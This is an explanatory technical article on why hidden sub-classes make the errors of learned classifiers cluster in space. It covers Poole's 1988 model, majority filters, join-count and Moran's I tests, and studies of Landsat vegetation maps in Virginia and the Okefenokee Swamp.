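# Spatially correlated errors in learned perception systems from hidden sub-classes

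## What clumped errors and hidden sub-classes are

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. The input may be one pixel of a satellite image, a whole chest X-ray or a frame from a car's camera. The classes may be "forest" and "non-forest", or "pneumothorax" (air trapped around a lung) and "no pneumothorax". People usually report a classifier's mistakes as a single rate, say 16 wrong pixels in every 100, which doesn't show where the mistakes fall. On many maps and images they fall in clumps, so a wrong pixel tends to have wrong neighbours. One cause is that a class contains several kinds of thing that nobody labelled separately, and the classifier does much worse on some of them than on others.

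### Classes and the kinds of thing inside them

A classifier learns its rule from labelled examples. Natural Resources Canada's tutorial *Image Classification and Analysis* describes the traditional method for satellite images. An analyst marks out "training areas" whose ground cover is already known. A program calculates a numerical signature for each class from the brightness of those areas in several bands of light, then assigns every pixel in the image to the class whose signature it most resembles. For a neural network, a training procedure instead adjusts the network's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its outputs match the labels on the examples. With either method, the output can only be one of the labelled classes.

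The tutorial distinguishes the classes an analyst wants (crops, forest types, rock types) from the groups of pixels that look alike in the data. The two rarely match one to one. A broad class such as forest may contain several groups that look different because the trees differ in age, species or density, or because part of the forest lies in shadow.

A *hidden sub-class* is a distinct kind of thing that the training labels do not mark separately from the rest of its class. Poole's 1988 conference paper, *Avoiding Class-Conditional Independence Assumptions in Image Classification*, gives the example of "non-forest", which includes lakes, buildings, parks and large gardens. Parks look much more like forest than lakes do. "Forest" has hidden sub-classes too, such as large burnt areas. The map-maker decides what the classes mean, and would still count a burnt patch as forest. Finer labels would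 help, but checking the ground is expensive, and people often have to reuse training data collected for another purpose.

Medical researchers call the same problem "hidden stratification". *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) uses the term for data with unrecognised subsets of cases that may affect how a model trains and performs. A "hidden stratum" in this literature is a hidden sub-class, and so is what Poole calls an "intrinsic class". Hospital records may not help to find one, because the groups on which medical models fail do not always match the information developers have about each image, according to *Beyond Metadata* (2026).

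### Two error maps with the same error rate

An *error map* shows where a classifier's output disagrees with a reference. Congalton (1988), in *Using Spatial Autocorrelation Analysis to Explore the Errors in Maps*, made such maps, which he calls difference images, for an agricultural area, a range area and a forest area. He compared a classification of Landsat satellite images with a reference that he assumed to be correct, and recorded agreement or disagreement at each point. Error maps usually mark a right pixel as 0 and a wrong one as 1, so the average over all pixels is the error rate.

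Here are two error maps of 100 pixels each. Every pixel is truly non-forest, and each # marks one that the classifier called forest.

```
Scattered errors          Clumped errors

. . # . . . . . . .       . . . . . . . . . .
. . . . . . # . . .       . # # # # . . . . .
# . . . . . # . . .       . # # # # . . . . .
. . . # . . . . . #       . # # # # . . . . .
. . . . . # . . . .       . # # # # . . . . .
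. # # . . . . # . .       . . . . . . . . . .
. . . . . # . . . .       . . . . . . . . . .
. . . . . # . . # .       . . . . . . . . . .
. # . . . . . . # .       . . . . . . . . . .
. . . . # . . . . .       . . . . . . . . . .
```

Both maps contain 16 errors, and each has 180 pairs of pixels that share a side. In the scattered map, both pixels are wrong in 4 of those pairs, which is about what chance would give. In the clumped map, both are wrong in 24. *Clumped errors* are errors that lie near other errors more often than they would by chance.

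Suppose someone now smooths the two maps with a majority filter, which gives each pixel the most common class in the three-by-three window around it. Such filters are in common use. *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* (Sialelli, Young and colleagues, 2026), a guide to making maps from satellite data, reports that the makers of WorldCereal, a global cropland map, apply one after classification. On the scattered map, the filter removes all 16 errors (counting the pixels just outside the square as right). On the clumped map, it corrects only the four corners of the block, leaving 12 errors, and running it again changes nothing because most of the pixels in the window around each remaining error are also wrong.

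Both maps show 16 pixels of forest where there is none, so their total forest areas are equally wrong. If each map is divided into four districts of 25 pixels, the scattered map has 3, 4, 4 and 5 pixels of false forest in the districts, while the clumped map has all 16 in one. A table of forest area by district based on the clumped map would be badly wrong for that district and exactly right for the other three. Sialelli and colleagues point out that counting pixels gives a biased area whenever false additions to a class and false omissions from it do not balance, which is usually the case. Counting more pixels does not remove this bias, and when the confusion is confined to one region, the bias is too.

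Maps of a quantity, such as tonnes of wood per hectare, go wrong in a slightly different way. If the errors at *n* pixels are independent, highs and lows tend to cancel, and the uncertainty of the average shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. With 10,000 pixels, each uncertain by 50 tonnes per hectare, the average is uncertain by only 0.5 tonnes per hectare. If instead the pixels come in patches of 100 and every pixel in a patch has the same error, there are only 100 independent errors, and the uncertainty of the average is 5 tonnes per hectare. Treating all 10,000 errors as independent would understate that uncertainty by a factor of ten.

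The pattern of errors also affects how much work it takes to check a map. Stehman (1992), in *Comparison of Systematic and Random Sampling for Estimating the Accuracy of Maps*, simulated accuracy checks on eight error maps. Two had almost the same error rate, 34.8% and 34.6%. One was an artificial pattern of repeating blocks, and the other was a land-cover map of Massachusetts with errors placed along the boundaries between cover types. Stehman estimated the error rate from points on a regular grid and compared the precision with that of randomly drawn points. With 5% of the pixels sampled, matching the precision of 1,000 random points took about 1,570 grid points on the block pattern and about 360 on the Massachusetts map.

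A second sensor helps less when it makes the same errors as the first. Suppose two detectors each miss one pedestrian in ten. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same pedestrian only one time in a hundred, so the second detector catches most of what the first misses. If they miss exactly the same pedestrians, both fail one time in ten and the second detector adds nothing. Shared errors also weaken a second data source used only as a check. Sialelli and colleagues warn that when a map and its reference data come from the same source or the same interpreters, their errors tend to agree, which makes the map look better than it is.

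### Independence, correlation and calibration

Two events are *independent* if learning about one does not change the chance of the other. For example, rolling a six on one die does not change the chance of rolling a six on the next. Two quantities are *correlated* if they tend to move together. Taller forest, for instance, usually holds more wood.

*Spatial autocorrelation* is correlation of a quantity with itself across space. For example, weather stations a kilometre apart usually report more similar temperatures than stations a thousand kilometres apart. UCGIS's *Spatial Autocorrelation*, an entry in a reference work on geographic information science, defines it as correlation that arises strictly from the relative positions of the observations, and adds that most real data show it to a moderate or strong degree. The entry also lists "a missing variable surrogate" as one interpretation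 of spatial autocorrelation. This interpretation suits hidden sub-classes well, because a clump on the error map may be the only visible sign of a park if nobody recorded which pixels are parkland.

Many methods that use neighbouring pixels make a narrower assumption, *class-conditional independence*, which means that once the class is known, the measurement at one pixel doesn't help predict the measurement at another. If two adjacent pixels are both non-forest and one has the dark tone of water, the other is probably water too, since lakes are larger than a pixel. The measurements are still correlated after the class is known, so the assumption fails.

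Classifiers often attach a confidence to each answer. *Calibration* means that the stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. Poole calls this "honesty". His test is to take all the pixels to which the classifier gave a probability between 0.7 and 0.8 and check whether about 75% of them are right. He found that many image classifiers were far from honest, nearly always because they were overconfident. Classifiers that used neighbouring pixels were the worst. Sialelli and colleagues describe modern neural networks as systematically overconfident too, and note that WorldCereal publishes a confidence layer with the warning that it "does not reflect actual accuracy".

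### What "near" can mean

On a map, "near" means a short distance over the ground, in metres or kilometres. In an image, it means a short distance in pixels, such as the distance between two points on the edge of a tumour in a brain scan. Both meanings are spatial in the strict sense.

Errors can also clump in a looser sense of space. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called its *embedding*, and similar inputs get similar lists. The embeddings of two spaniel photographs lie close together, and that of a fire engine photograph lies far from both, wherever the photographs were taken. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes a family of methods that group inputs by their embeddings and look for groups with many errors. It also cautions that training encourages a network to ignore variation that does not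 help with the labels, such as differences in how a machine took the image. Two sub-classes that differ only in that respect may end up mixed together in the embedding, and then grouping by embedding will not separate them.

Two detectors can fail on the same object. For example, a camera and a laser scanner on the same car may both fail on the same pedestrian at the same moment. It makes sense to treat such shared failures together with clumps of errors on a map, because a hidden sub-class can produce both. But "spatial correlation" doesn't describe shared failures well, since there may be no distance between them to measure.

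### The two conditions

For hidden sub-classes to make errors clump, the classifier's error rate must differ between sub-classes, and members of the same sub-class must lie near each other.

An invented example shows why it takes both. Suppose a fifth of all non-forest is parkland, and the classifier gets 60% of parkland pixels wrong but only 5% of the rest. The overall error rate is 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 16%, as in the squares above. Suppose also that errors fall at random within each sub-class. Parkland accounts for 12 of every 16 errors, so a wrong pixel has a 75% chance of being parkland. If parks are large, its neighbour almost certainly belongs to the same sub-class, and the chance that the neighbour is also wrong is 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.05, or about 46%, compared with 16% for a pixel picked without regard to its neighbours.

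The effect requires both conditions. If the classifier got 16% of pixels wrong both in parks and elsewhere, the parks would still be clumped, but an error at one pixel would not change the chance of an error at the next. If the parkland were single pixels scattered at random through the city, the classifier would still do just as badly on it, but the neighbour of a wrong pixel would be wrong only 16% of the time.

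Stated confidence can mislead. With the same numbers, a classifier that assigned 84% confidence to every non-forest pixel would pass a calibration test on the whole map, where it is right 84% of the time, even though it would be right only 40% of the time in the parks.

Two detectors viewing the same scene face the same objects, and so the same hidden sub-classes, which makes their misses correlated. Suppose a hard sub-class makes up a fifth of objects, and each detector misses 60% of those and 5% of the rest. If nothing else links their misses, both detectors miss the same object about 7.4% of the time. Each detector's overall miss rate is 16%, so if their misses were independent, both would miss only 2.6% of the time.

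Clumps have other causes, such as blurred boundaries between cover types and haze that covers many pixels at once, so a clump on an error map does not by itself prove that a hidden sub-class is there. Poole expressed the two conditions as a probability model, which can be used to calculate how much worse a classifier performs when it ignores them.

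## A forest map: why hidden sub-classes make errors clump

Poole's 1988 paper shows three versions of a forest map: the true map, one with errors scattered at random, and one with errors in clumps. Poole compared the clumps to bursts of errors on a communications link and argued that real classifiers produce clumped errors. Many methods then in use for improving a map using neighbouring pixels assumed that errors were scattered at random. Poole proposed a different assumption and calculated how much the old one worsened the results.

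### A layer between class and measurement

In the usual model, every pixel *i* has a class *Y*, such as forest or non-forest, and a measurement *X*, such as its brightness in several bands of light. Neighbouring pixels tend to share a class. The model also includes class-conditional independence, so for any two pixels *i* and *k*:

```
p(Xi, Xk | Yi, Yk)  =  p(Xi | Yi) × p(Xk | Yk)
```

Poole notes that a classifier working pixel by pixel should then make errors with no spatial correlation. Strictly, this holds only within a class. If the classifier mislabels 5% of forest pixels and 20% of non-forest pixels, its errors will be denser in patches of non-forest. But within a patch, the usual model predicts no clumping beyond chance.

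Poole put a hidden sub-class, *Z*, between the class and the measurement. A matrix, P(*Z*|*Y*), has one row for each class and one column for each sub-class. Each entry is the share of the class that belongs to the sub-class, so every row adds up to 1. With invented numbers, the matrix for a forest map might be:

| | Standing trees | Burnt ground | Parks | Lakes | Buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
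| Forest | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Non-forest | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Each column here has only one entry above zero, so the sub-class determines the class. The model also allows a sub-class to occur in more than one class. Deep shadow, for example, falls on both woods and streets, so its column would have entries above zero in both rows, and even a classifier that recognised shadow perfectly could not tell which class lay under it.

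Poole then assumed that sub-classes form patches, and that measurements are independent only once the sub-class is given. In this model, two pixels in the same lake resemble each other only because both are water. If every class has exactly one sub-class of its own, the new model is the same as the old one.

The pattern-recognition researcher Robert Haralick did not think the old model needed repair. Poole quotes him as maintaining that class-conditional independence holds "in virtually all signal and image processing situations". In another paper from the same year, *Decision Making in Context* (1983), Haralick reasoned that measurement is local, so nothing about any other pixel affects a sensor's reading of a given pixel. He also assumed that the reading depends only on that pixel's true label.

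The first claim, about sensors, is often roughly right. The second is plausible for a label such as "lake", but not for "non-forest", which covers both water and roofs. Poole's model therefore keeps Haralick's assumption but applies it one level down, to labels that nobody recorded. Haralick did not think such assumptions held at every distance. He wrote that when a method draws on wider surroundings at each step, researchers must work out, for each application, how far it can go before the independence assumptions fail.

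Poole mentions a 1987 simulation study in which Mohn and colleagues modelled the correlation between measurements directly, by assuming that it falls off exponentially with distance. In Poole's approach, the patches produce the correlation, so he didn't need to assume such a curve. He considered his approach simpler and more intuitive.

### Two rules for classifying a region

To calculate the harm done by the old assumption, Poole applied his model to an existing program called ECHO, short for "extraction and classification of homogeneous objects". *Classification of Multispectral Image Data by Extraction and Classification of Homogeneous Objects* (Kettig and Landgrebe, 1976) describes how it works. ECHO first divides the image into small cells, for example two by two pixels. If the pixels in a cell differ too much, the cell probably straddles a boundary, and ECHO classifies its pixels one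 at a time. It compares each remaining cell with neighboring regions and merges the cell into one of them if the two are statistically similar. Regions grow this way until they reach their natural edges.

ECHO then gives each region a single class. For every candidate class, it multiplies the probabilities of all the pixels' measurements given that class, and picks the class with the largest product. This is the right calculation if the measurements are independent given the class, which Kettig and Landgrebe assumed "for simplicity".

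The merging step makes the assumption riskier. A lake and the park beside it look different, so ECHO tends to keep them apart even though both are non-forest. Most regions will then contain a single sub-class, and pixels within a region will resemble each other more than random non-forest pixels would.

For a region of *n* pixels, Poole wrote the probability of the measurements given a class in two ways:

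```
Usual rule:       p(X | Y)  =  ∏i  Σm  P(Zm | Y) · p(Xi | Zm)

Corrected rule:   p(X | Y)  =  Σm  P(Zm | Y) · ∏i  p(Xi | Zm)
```

Σm means a sum over the sub-classes and ∏i a product over the pixels. Under either rule, the classifier multiplies the result by the class's *prior* probability (how likely the class is before the measurements are considered) and picks the class with the highest product. ECHO ignored priors, but Poole included them because that gives the lowest error in theory.

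The usual rule averages over sub-classes at each pixel, then multiplies the results across pixels. In effect, each pixel draws its sub-class independently, so a single small region of non-forest might be water, roof, park and water again. The corrected rule first multiplies across pixels to calculate how well each sub-class explains all of them together, then averages over sub-classes.

### The numerical experiment

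Poole compared the rules on the smallest case that shows a difference, with two classes, three sub-classes and a measurement that can only be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. Class 1 is all one sub-class, A, whose measurements spread widely around 3. Class 2 is 40% sub-class B, with measurements tightly around 3, and 60% sub-class C, with measurements tightly around 1. He specified these as bell curves, and they give the following probabilities:

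| Measurement | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (all of class 1) | 15% | 22% | 25% | 22% | 15% |
| B (40% of class 2) | 0.03% | 11% | 79% | 11% | 0.03% |
| C (60% of class 2) | 88% | 12% | 0.03% | 0% | 0% |
| Class 2 as a whole | 53% | 11% | 31% | 4% | 0.01% |

Poole found that under the usual rule, the error rate was erratic and rose once a region had more than four pixels, while the classifier's prediction of its error rate kept falling. With the corrected rule, the error rate fell with every added pixel.

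A region with the measurements 3, 3, 3, 3 and 4 shows how the usual rule goes wrong. Under that rule, each 3 favours class 2 by only 1.25 to 1, because most of class 2 is sub-class C, which almost never produces a 3. The single 4 favours class 1 by 5.2 to 1, so the product of the five ratios favours class 1 by about 2 to 1. The corrected rule evaluates the five measurements together. Four 3s and a 4 are typical of sub-class B but unlikely from A, so it favours class 2 by about 18 to 1.

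The table below recalculates the experiment, assuming the two classes are equally common. Poole's graph may use different priors, so the figures may not match his.

| Pixels in region | Usual rule: predicted error | Usual rule: true error | Usual rule: true error on B | Corrected rule: true error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.0% | 28.0% | 21% | 28.0% |
| 2 | 20.0% | 19.6% | 38% | 15.8% |
| 3 | 15.2% | 18.8% | 51% | 9.5% |
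| 4 | 11.6% | 17.0% | 41% | 6.4% |
| 5 | 8.7% | 15.7% | 49% | 3.8% |

With equal priors, the true error starts rising later than in Poole's graph and is still falling slightly at six pixels. It must eventually rise, because the average pixel in a region of sub-class B counts slightly towards class 1 under the usual rule. As the region gets more pixels, the rule therefore tends to assign a higher probability to class 1, which is the wrong answer. In very large regions, it gets sub-class B wrong almost every time, whatever the priors. B is 40% of class 2, so with equal priors the overall error climbs to 20%, while the predicted error goes to zero.

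As the first row of the table shows, the two rules are the same formula for a single pixel, so hidden sub-classes make no difference to which one a classifier should use. Textbooks of the time warned analysts against mixing several kinds of ground in one class, but Poole explains that they usually gave a different reason. Common classifiers fitted one bell curve to each class, and a mixture doesn't look like one bell curve. A more flexible classifier avoids that problem. Poole's example is a nearest-neighbour method, which labels a pixel by the most similar training examples and can follow a distribution of any shape. Such a classifier can be as accurate on each single pixel as the measurements allow, and still fail when someone combines its results for several pixels as if they were independent.

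### How strongly errors correlate

Poole gives no formula for the correlation between errors, but his model implies a short one. Let *e(z)* be the share of pixels that a pixel-by-pixel classifier gets wrong in sub-class *z*, and let *ē* be its error rate over the whole map. Take two pixels in the same patch. They share a sub-class, and given that sub-class their errors are independent, so both are wrong with probability *e(z)*². Over all patches, the chance that both are wrong is the average of *e(z)*². If errors were independent, it would be *ē*². The covariance is the difference between the two:

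```
Cov(error at i, error at k)  =  average of e(z)²  −  ē²  =  Var( e(z) )
```

So the covariance of two errors in one patch is the variance of the error rate across sub-classes. A variance can't be negative, so hidden sub-classes can make errors within a patch positively correlated but never negatively correlated. Dividing the covariance by the variance of a single error, *ē*(1 − *ē*), gives the correlation.

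Suppose a classifier gets 2% of pixels wrong on 90% of the map and 62% wrong on the other 10%. The overall error rate is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.62, or 8%. The average of *e(z)*² is 0.9 × 0.0004 + 0.1 × 0.3844, or 0.0388. Subtracting 0.08² leaves a covariance of 0.0324, and dividing by 0.08 × 0.92 gives a correlation of 0.44. If one pixel in a patch is wrong, the chance that another pixel in that patch is also wrong is 0.0388 / 0.08, or 48.5%, about six times the overall rate.

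Neighbouring pixels in a real map sometimes lie in different patches. If two pixels share a patch with probability *s*, and their sub-classes are otherwise unrelated, the covariance is *s* times what it would be if they always shared one. At *s* = 0.8, the correlation in the example falls to 0.35. *s* shrinks as the pixels get farther apart, so the correlation fades over roughly the width of a patch. The same formula applies to redundant detectors that look at the same object, with *s* = 1.

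Now suppose someone tries to improve the map by taking a majority vote among pixels of the same patch. If a pixel is wrong with probability *e*, a vote of three is wrong with probability 3*e*² − 2*e*³. The formula applies separately to each sub-class, and larger votes work in the same way:

| Pixels voting | Error on the easier 90% | Error on the harder 10% | Error on the whole map | Error if all pixels were independent |
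|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 62% | 8% | 8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 68% | 6.9% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 72% | 7.2% | 0.45% |
| 13 | about 0% | 81% | 8.1% | 0.002% |

A vote of three pixels reduces the overall error a little, but much less than it would if errors were independent, and it makes the harder sub-class worse. A vote of five does worse than a vote of three, and a vote of thirteen does worse than no vote. With very large votes the error settles at 10%, because the vote then gets the harder sub-class wrong everywhere and the rest right.

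Voting harms the harder sub-class only because the classifier's error rate there is above one half. If the classifier got 40% of it wrong instead of 62%, a vote of three would lower the error rate to 35%, and larger votes would lower it further. The errors would still clump, and voting would still help less than it would if the errors were independent.

### Overconfidence

A classifier that treats five readings of one lake as independent evidence will be overconfident. In the recalculated experiment, the usual rule's predicted error rate on five-pixel regions is 8.7%, but its actual error rate is 15.7%.

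Combining pixels can cause overconfidence even without hidden sub-classes. Two years later, in *Optimal probabilistic relaxation labeling*, Poole studied a family of methods that start with a probability for each pixel and repeatedly adjust it using the pixel's immediate neighbours. He analysed a simple one-dimensional image in which class-conditional independence held exactly. The first adjustment can be exactly right, but most methods kept applying the same one, which drove the probabilities rapidly towards 0 or 1 without a matching gain in accuracy. This happened because, after one round, each neighbour's probability already contains evidence from the pixel itself, and the next round counts that evidence again.

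His remedy was to train a separate adjustment for each round on images with known classes, so that the program learned what a given set of neighbouring probabilities was really worth. On a test image made of different textures, he compared the actual error rate with the one that the program's own probabilities implied:

| | Before any adjustment | After round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
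| Actual error | 38.9% | 13.2% | 7.5% | 6.3% | 6.4% |
| Predicted error | 23.0% | 11.3% | 6.9% | 5.6% | 5.2% |

The program was overconfident at every stage, but far less so after training on neighbourhoods. This approach is better suited to hidden sub-classes because it learns from real groups of pixels and does not have to assume independence. However, it can run short of training data. Each round draws on a larger area, and Poole expected the training images to become less representative as the areas grew.

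In the 1990 paper, Poole also proved that if measurements are independent given the class, a program can discard the original measurements after the first step and keep only the class probabilities without losing anything useful. That guarantee no longer applies when there are hidden sub-classes. For example, a pixel of water and a pixel of roof may both be labelled "99% non-forest". Those two probabilities don't show whether the pixels come from one lake or a mixture, so a later step that has only the probabilities can't apply the corrected rule.

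### Evidence from real images

Poole's 1988 results are theoretical, as he acknowledged. He calculated the "actual" error rates by assuming his model was exactly right, and he had not built a classifier based on it. He called the motivation for the model entirely intuitive.

The methods Poole criticised had mostly done well on real images. Kettig and Landgrebe tested ECHO and pixel-by-pixel classification on two aircraft images and two Landsat images, and the pixel-by-pixel method had the highest error rate on all four. Landgrebe's (1980) overview of ECHO, the version Poole analysed, also reported better accuracy. *Context classifier* (1985) reports that a different method using surrounding pixels improved overall accuracy by 4 to 8 percent.

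These gains are compatible with Poole's argument, because a method can remove scattered errors and leave the clumps, as the vote of three did in the earlier example. The choice of labels also matters. The categories in Kettig and Landgrebe's images were agriculture, forest, town, mining and water, but the classifier for one Landsat image used 14 spectral classes, so the analysts had probably already split the broad categories. In one aircraft image, "wooded pasture", which might easily have been a hidden sub-class, had its own label, and ECHO removed most of the confusion there.

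In *Multispectral Image Context Classification Using Stochastic Relaxation*, Zhang, Haralick and Campbell (1990) later tested a Landsat scene of Roanoke, Virginia, with random-field smoothing, which favours maps in which neighbouring pixels agree. Overall accuracy rose from 59.6% to 73.3%. The number of urban pixels mistaken for forest fell from about 1,620 to 120, contrary to what Poole's example of parks would suggest. But Zhang and colleagues describe the land cover there as a complex pattern of small parcels. In patches that small, a pixel has many neighbours from other sub-classes, so smoothing should work well. The number of correctly classified forest pixels, however, fell by a fifth, and it isn't clear from the published counts whether a particular kind of forest was responsible.

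Zhang and colleagues also tested their method on simulated images. They drew each pixel's measurement independently given its class, and called such data "an idealization" of real images. These simulations can't reveal the failure Poole described because they have no hidden sub-classes.

### Finding the sub-classes

The corrected rule requires the distribution of measurements in each sub-class and the matrix P(*Z*|*Y*), neither of which ordinary training data contain. Poole proposed a way to estimate both without more field visits. It requires a training image with randomly chosen points labelled by broad class.

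A program first divides the image into regions of similar pixels, as ECHO does, and treats each region as a sub-class. It then calculates the mean and spread of each region's measurements and pools regions that do not differ significantly, so forty separate lakes might become one sub-class. Finally, it counts the labelled points in each sub-class. If 20% of the points labelled non-forest fall in one sub-class, the entry for that sub-class in the non-forest row is 0.2. Some sub-classes will contain too few labelled points, or none. Poole suggested either merging such a sub-class with the one it most resembles or assigning it to an extra "reject" class. He thought the second option might be more useful.

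The extra class would let a map mark ground that none of its labels cover. The pooling step looks less sound. In a large region, even a trivial difference in brightness is statistically significant, so a strict test could leave every big lake as a separate sub-class with hardly any labelled points. A loose test could merge parks with forest, the confusion the procedure is supposed to resolve. Poole left building such a classifier, and testing whether it improved a real map, to further work.

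## Satellite maps of vegetation: reading hidden structure from error maps

Poole's model predicts that, within a class, wrong pixels will touch other wrong pixels more often than they would by chance, which anyone with an error map can check. Geographers already had statistical tests for this kind of pattern, and some applied them to satellite maps and found that errors clustered in a Virginia forest and a Georgia swamp. The cause was harder to identify, because hidden sub-classes are only one of several things that make errors cluster.

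### Counting joins

A *join* is a pair of pixels that share a side. The join-count test counts the joins in which both pixels are wrong and compares the total with what random placement would give. If a map has *N* pixels and *J* joins, and *n* of the pixels are wrong, the expected number is:

```
Expected error-error joins  =  J × n(n − 1) / ( N(N − 1) )
```

The fraction is the chance that two different pixels picked at random are both wrong. A six-by-six map has 60 joins, so with nine errors the expected number is 60 × 72 / 1,260, or 3.4. Here are two such maps:

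```
Scattered errors      Clumped errors

. # . . . #           . . . . . .
. # . . . .           . # # # . .
. . . # # .           . # # # . .
# . . . . .           . # # # . .
. . # . . #           . . . . . .
. . . . . #           . . . . . .
```

| | Expected by chance | Scattered map | Clumped map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pixels wrong | 3.4 | 3 | 12 |
| One wrong, one right | 23.1 | 23 | 12 |
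| Both right | 33.4 | 34 | 36 |

Under random placement, the count of error-error joins has a standard deviation of about 1.4, so 12 is roughly six standard deviations above the mean. Only 16 of the roughly 94 million ways to place nine errors on this map give 12 joins, because the errors must form a solid three-by-three square. A larger map has too many arrangements to list, so a program shuffles the errors many times and records how often a shuffled map has at least as many joins as the real one.

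The result depends on where the shuffled errors can fall. Suppose all nine errors are non-forest pixels, and non-forest covers only the four-by-four square in the top left corner. Shuffling the errors within that square gives 7.2 joins on average. Twelve joins is still unusual, since only 4 of the 11,440 possible arrangements have that many, but much of the original excess came from non-forest having a higher error rate than forest. A test for hidden sub-classes should therefore shuffle errors only within their true class.

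### Moran's I, correlograms and local statistics

*Moran's I* condenses the same information into one number, and also works for quantities such as brightness:

```
I  =  (N / W) × Σi Σj wij (xi − x̄)(xj − x̄)  /  Σi (xi − x̄)²
```

On an error map, *x* is 1 for a wrong pixel and 0 for a correct one, and *x̄* is the error rate. The weight *wij* is 1 if pixels *i* and *j* are neighbours and 0 if not, and *W* is the sum of all the weights. Neighbours with the same value raise the total, and neighbours with different values lower it. The clumped map has an *I* of 0.60 and the scattered map has an *I* of −0.04. Random placement gives −1/(*N* − 1) on average, which is −0.03 here. For adjacent pixels on an error map, *I* is roughly the correlation between their errors, so an analyst can compare it with the correlation that the covariance formula predicts from sub-class error rates.

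A *correlogram* plots this measure against distance, or "lag". In the clumped map, *I* falls from 0.60 for pixels one step apart along a row or column to 0.17 at two steps and −0.33 at three. The block is three pixels wide, so no two of its pixels are three steps apart along a row or column. On a real map with patches of many sizes, the curve usually declines more smoothly, and the distance at which it approaches zero roughly indicates how wide the clumps are.

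*Local statistics* repeat the calculation around each pixel to show where the clumps are, which neither number does. The simplest version counts the errors in a small window and compares the count with the number expected from the overall error rate. A three-by-three window centred on the block contains nine errors, against an expected 2.25. A local version of Moran's *I* compares each pixel with its neighbours, as the full formula does, so it also picks out patches where the classifier is unusually reliable.

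Testing a local statistic at the usual 5% level for every pixel on a 39,000-pixel map would flag almost 2,000 places even if the errors were scattered at random. Neighbouring windows overlap, so these false alarms would form clusters. Analysts need a stricter threshold, or a second map to check what they found on the first.

### Virginia: training pixels too close together

In *Spatial Correlation Effects upon Accuracy of Supervised Classification of Land Cover* (1981), Campbell traced some clumped errors to how analysts chose their training data. They usually took every pixel in a training area. If neighbouring pixels resemble each other, such an area contains less variety than the class as a whole.

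Campbell used Landsat images of an area south-west of Richmond, Virginia, from six dates in 1974. He picked an eight-by-eight block of oak-hickory forest that looked as uniform as he could reasonably expect, well away from the forest's edge. Even there, brightness at nearby pixels was usually correlated over the first few lags. He then drew 16 of the 64 pixels in two ways, as a four-by-four square and at random. The average brightness hardly differed between the two samples, but the variance did:

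| Landsat band | Variance, 16 adjacent pixels | Variance, 16 random pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.40 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 1.01 | 3.50 |
| 6 | 14.00 | 23.15 |
| 7 | 8.92 | 11.58 |

The expected variance within a sample is σ²(1 − *r̄*), where σ² is the true variance of the class and *r̄* is the average correlation between pairs of pixels in the sample. If the random samples come close to the true variance, the figures imply an average correlation inside the four-by-four square of about 0.7 for band 5 and about 0.2 for band 7. Both estimates are rough because the figures are averages over only three trials.

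A classifier trained on the square underestimates how much forest varies. In band 5, a forest pixel three brightness units from the average is three standard deviations away based on the adjacent sample, but only 1.6 based on the random one. The classifier is therefore more likely to assign an unusual piece of forest to another class with a wider spread.

Campbell tested both kinds of training on 121 pixels of nearby forest and 30 of pasture. The classifier got all 151 right when trained on random pixels, but when trained on adjacent ones it labelled 18 of the forest pixels as pasture (15, according to the caption of his map). A test for clustering showed that the pattern of errors was unlikely to arise by chance. Seven of the errors touched each other, and Campbell pointed out that anyone who didn't know the area could mistake them for a real field, whereas people tend to recognise isolated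 wrong pixels as errors.

This result is close to an example of a hidden sub-class, though Campbell did not use that idea. His aerial photographs showed small variations in tree density, and a compact training square can miss some of the densities found elsewhere. Forest with the missed densities is then a sub-class that the classifier was not trained on.

Better placement of the training pixels did not remove every clump. Campbell repeated the comparison on 250 forest pixels at all six dates:

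| | Feb | Apr | May | Jun | Sep | Nov |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, adjacent training pixels | 93% | 100% | 85% | 64% | 89% | 99% |
| Correct, random training pixels | 100% | 100% | 100% | 62% | 94% | 99% |

The errors that remained with random training in June, September and November also tended to cluster, so something else must have contributed. Moisture in the air had degraded the June image. Campbell thought this might explain the poor June results but had no specific evidence.

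### Farmland, range, forest and swamp

In 1988, Congalton compared the patterns of error in his difference images of farmland, range and forest, both by eye and with autocorrelation statistics. He considered the patches of error on farmland a simple pattern and the lines of error in forest a complex one. His companion paper, *A Comparison of Sampling Schemes Used in Generating Error Matrices*, grouped range with farmland as the less complex landscapes. Stehman later designed an artificial pattern of repeating blocks to resemble the range map.

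A likely reason for the difference is that a farmer plants a whole field with one crop. If the classifier does not recognise the crop, it gets the entire field wrong, which produces a patch of errors. Forest types blend into each other, so errors tend to form lines along the transitions. Patches therefore fit the idea of a hidden sub-class better than lines do. Pugh and Congalton (2001) applied the method to maps of forest types in *Applying Spatial Autocorrelation Analysis to Evaluate Error in New England Forest-Cover-Type Maps*.

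The Okefenokee Swamp, mostly in southern Georgia, has both kinds of pattern. *The Influence of Geographic Sampling Methods on Vegetation Map Accuracy Evaluation* (Lo and Watson, 1998) compared a Landsat map of two areas of the swamp with an exhaustive field survey. Such surveys are rare, and people normally check only a small sample of points, few of them adjacent. The full survey let Lo and Watson make an error map of all 39,191 classified pixels.

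Lo and Watson's field map had 21 vegetation classes, and the classifier got only 43% of pixels right. When they merged the 21 classes into six, based on which species grow together, accuracy rose to 63.6%. Merging removes an error whenever the classifier has confused two classes in the same group, such as pine swamp and young upland pine. If the six-class map is the old one relabelled, more than a third of the original errors were confusions within a group.

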